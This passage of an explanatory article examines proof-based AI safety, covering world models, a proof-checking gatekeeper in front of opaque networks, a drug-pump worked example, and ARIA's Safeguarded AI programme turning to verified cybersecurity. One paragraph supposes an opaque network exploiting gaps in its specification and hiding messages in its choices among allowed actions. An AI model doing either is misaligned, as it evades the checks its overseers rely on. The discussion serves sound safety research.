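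Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They also argue that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then probably nothing else can ensure it either.

Every safety argument rests on assumptions. Threat modelling makes them explicit, as a proof does, and takes less work. The advantage of a proof is that its list of assumptions is complete. If the theorem about the DNA machine is correct and all its assumptions hold, the machine can't make an unapproved sequence, however clever the attacker is. A threat model doesn't guarantee this, because the people who wrote it may have overlooked a threat. The advantage is large when the list is short and people can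 check each item, as with a signature check that only receives orders over a network. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the list would include a large part of medicine and psychology, and a proof based on it would add little.

The paper that proposes the framework also argues that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably. Such a system must predict the world well, so an accurate enough world model must be possible. This is plausible, but that model would be in the system's weights, where nobody could read it or use it in a proof. Getting it out would be another extraction problem, which researchers have solved only for very small networks. A proof of safety must also cover the consequences of every plan, whereas an attacker needs to predict the consequences of only one.

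### Gatekeepers

Omohundro would leave large transformers unverified and put a gatekeeper in front of them, which works as follows:

1. People write a world model and a specification.
2. The network proposes an action, together with a proof that the action meets the specification according to the world model.
3. The gatekeeper runs a proof checker on that proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the gatekeeper carries out the action. Otherwise it takes a fallback action that engineers have already proved safe.

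Every action that gets through then meets the specification, regardless of the network's computations or goals. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network's size.

Suppose an opaque network controls the drug pump, the drug spreads through 20 litres, and the concentration is now 1.5 milligrams per litre. A dose of d milligrams over the next hour can raise the concentration by at most d/20. If the network requests 10 milligrams, the concentration can reach at most 2, so the gatekeeper can approve the request. If the network requests 15, the concentration might reach 2.25, so the gatekeeper refuses.

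This proof doesn't depend on how fast the body clears the drug, but it does depend on the volume and the current concentration. If the true concentration is 1.9 and the sensor reads 1.5, the gatekeeper approves 10 milligrams and the concentration may reach 2.4. A gatekeeper therefore has the same world-model problem as extracted code. The fallback can also be a problem. Giving no drug keeps the concentration low but may harm a patient who needs it, and a self-driving car can't switch off its controller on a motorway.

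For many purposes, a gatekeeper makes code distillation unnecessary. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper already allows for this, saying that people can require even inscrutable AI systems to provide proofs for the actions they recommend. The developer keeps the network's full ability without needing to know what algorithm it learned, and can replace the network with a better one without verifying anything new. This is a big advantage, given how hard it has been to extract programs from anything but small networks.

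In return, extracted code is faster, because the developer proves things about it once, while a gatekeeper may need a new proof for every action. A fixed program also doesn't search for gaps in its specification. An opaque network chooses freely among the actions that the gatekeeper allows, so if it has harmful aims, it can pick the one that does the most damage the specification overlooks. It could also use its choices to send messages, since each choice among 1,024 allowed actions can carry ten bits of information. People have a reasonable chance of noticing such behaviour in an extracted program that is short enough to read, but probably not in a long one.

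Neither approach does much for open-ended conversation. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on very many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. They consider requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a network's beliefs.

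A gatekeeper also controls only the systems connected to it, so anyone who can run a powerful model on their own computer can bypass the gatekeeper. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to build the check into the chips could close this gap, but it would require worldwide agreement and hardware protected against tampering, which they still list as an unsolved challenge.

### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, run by ARIA, set out to build gatekeepers for the physical world. It originally planned, in early 2024, to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. One group of teams would develop tools for writing and checking models and proofs, a second would train specialised AI to use those tools, and a third would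 apply the results.

ARIA dropped the second part in November 2025. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple said he had thought he would probably fund none of the applicants for the main phase. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and its chief executive agreed. According to the programme thesis ARIA published in May 2026, £18m moved from machine learning to the tools.

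ARIA then also cancelled the next phase of funding for applications in physical systems, but let teams already at work finish. One of them had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain to find out where such guarantees would be useful. According to ARIA's programme page, the pace of AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The thesis adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. If anyone can run a dangerous model without a gatekeeper, it makes more sense to protect the systems that the model might attack.

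ARIA's programme now puts cybersecurity first. In a call that closed on 1 July 2026, it sought proposals for the most ambitious security-critical systems that teams could verify today. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment now often communicates over the internet instead of dedicated wires. As the tools improve, ARIA plans to move on to hardware and then to systems that control physical processes. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time for those later stages.

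Dalrymple said ARIA changed the order because AI was changing society sooner than expected and results come faster in information technology. ARIA didn't say that guarantees about the physical world had proved impossible, but the change also fits the technical arguments. A firewall receives only sequences of bytes, so engineers can require it to behave correctly on every possible sequence without predicting what an attacker will send. This requirement is close to the top of the framework's scale for world models, and it takes no knowledge of medicine or weather. A guarantee for a power grid's controller requires a model of demand, storms and ageing equipment.

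ARIA's main precedent, an earlier American research programme called HACMS, also shows the present limits of such proofs. Its verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers, even aboard a manned helicopter. The proofs showed that the software would meet its specification, but not that the helicopter would fly safely.

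Even verified software depends on assumptions about the machine it runs on. For example, if the formal model leaves out time, an attacker might learn a secret key by timing a firewall's replies. Ammann writes in the thesis that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on specifications and assumptions, so people must examine those most carefully. ARIA's call for proposals had two tracks, one to fund teams that build verified components and the other to fund teams that attack them.
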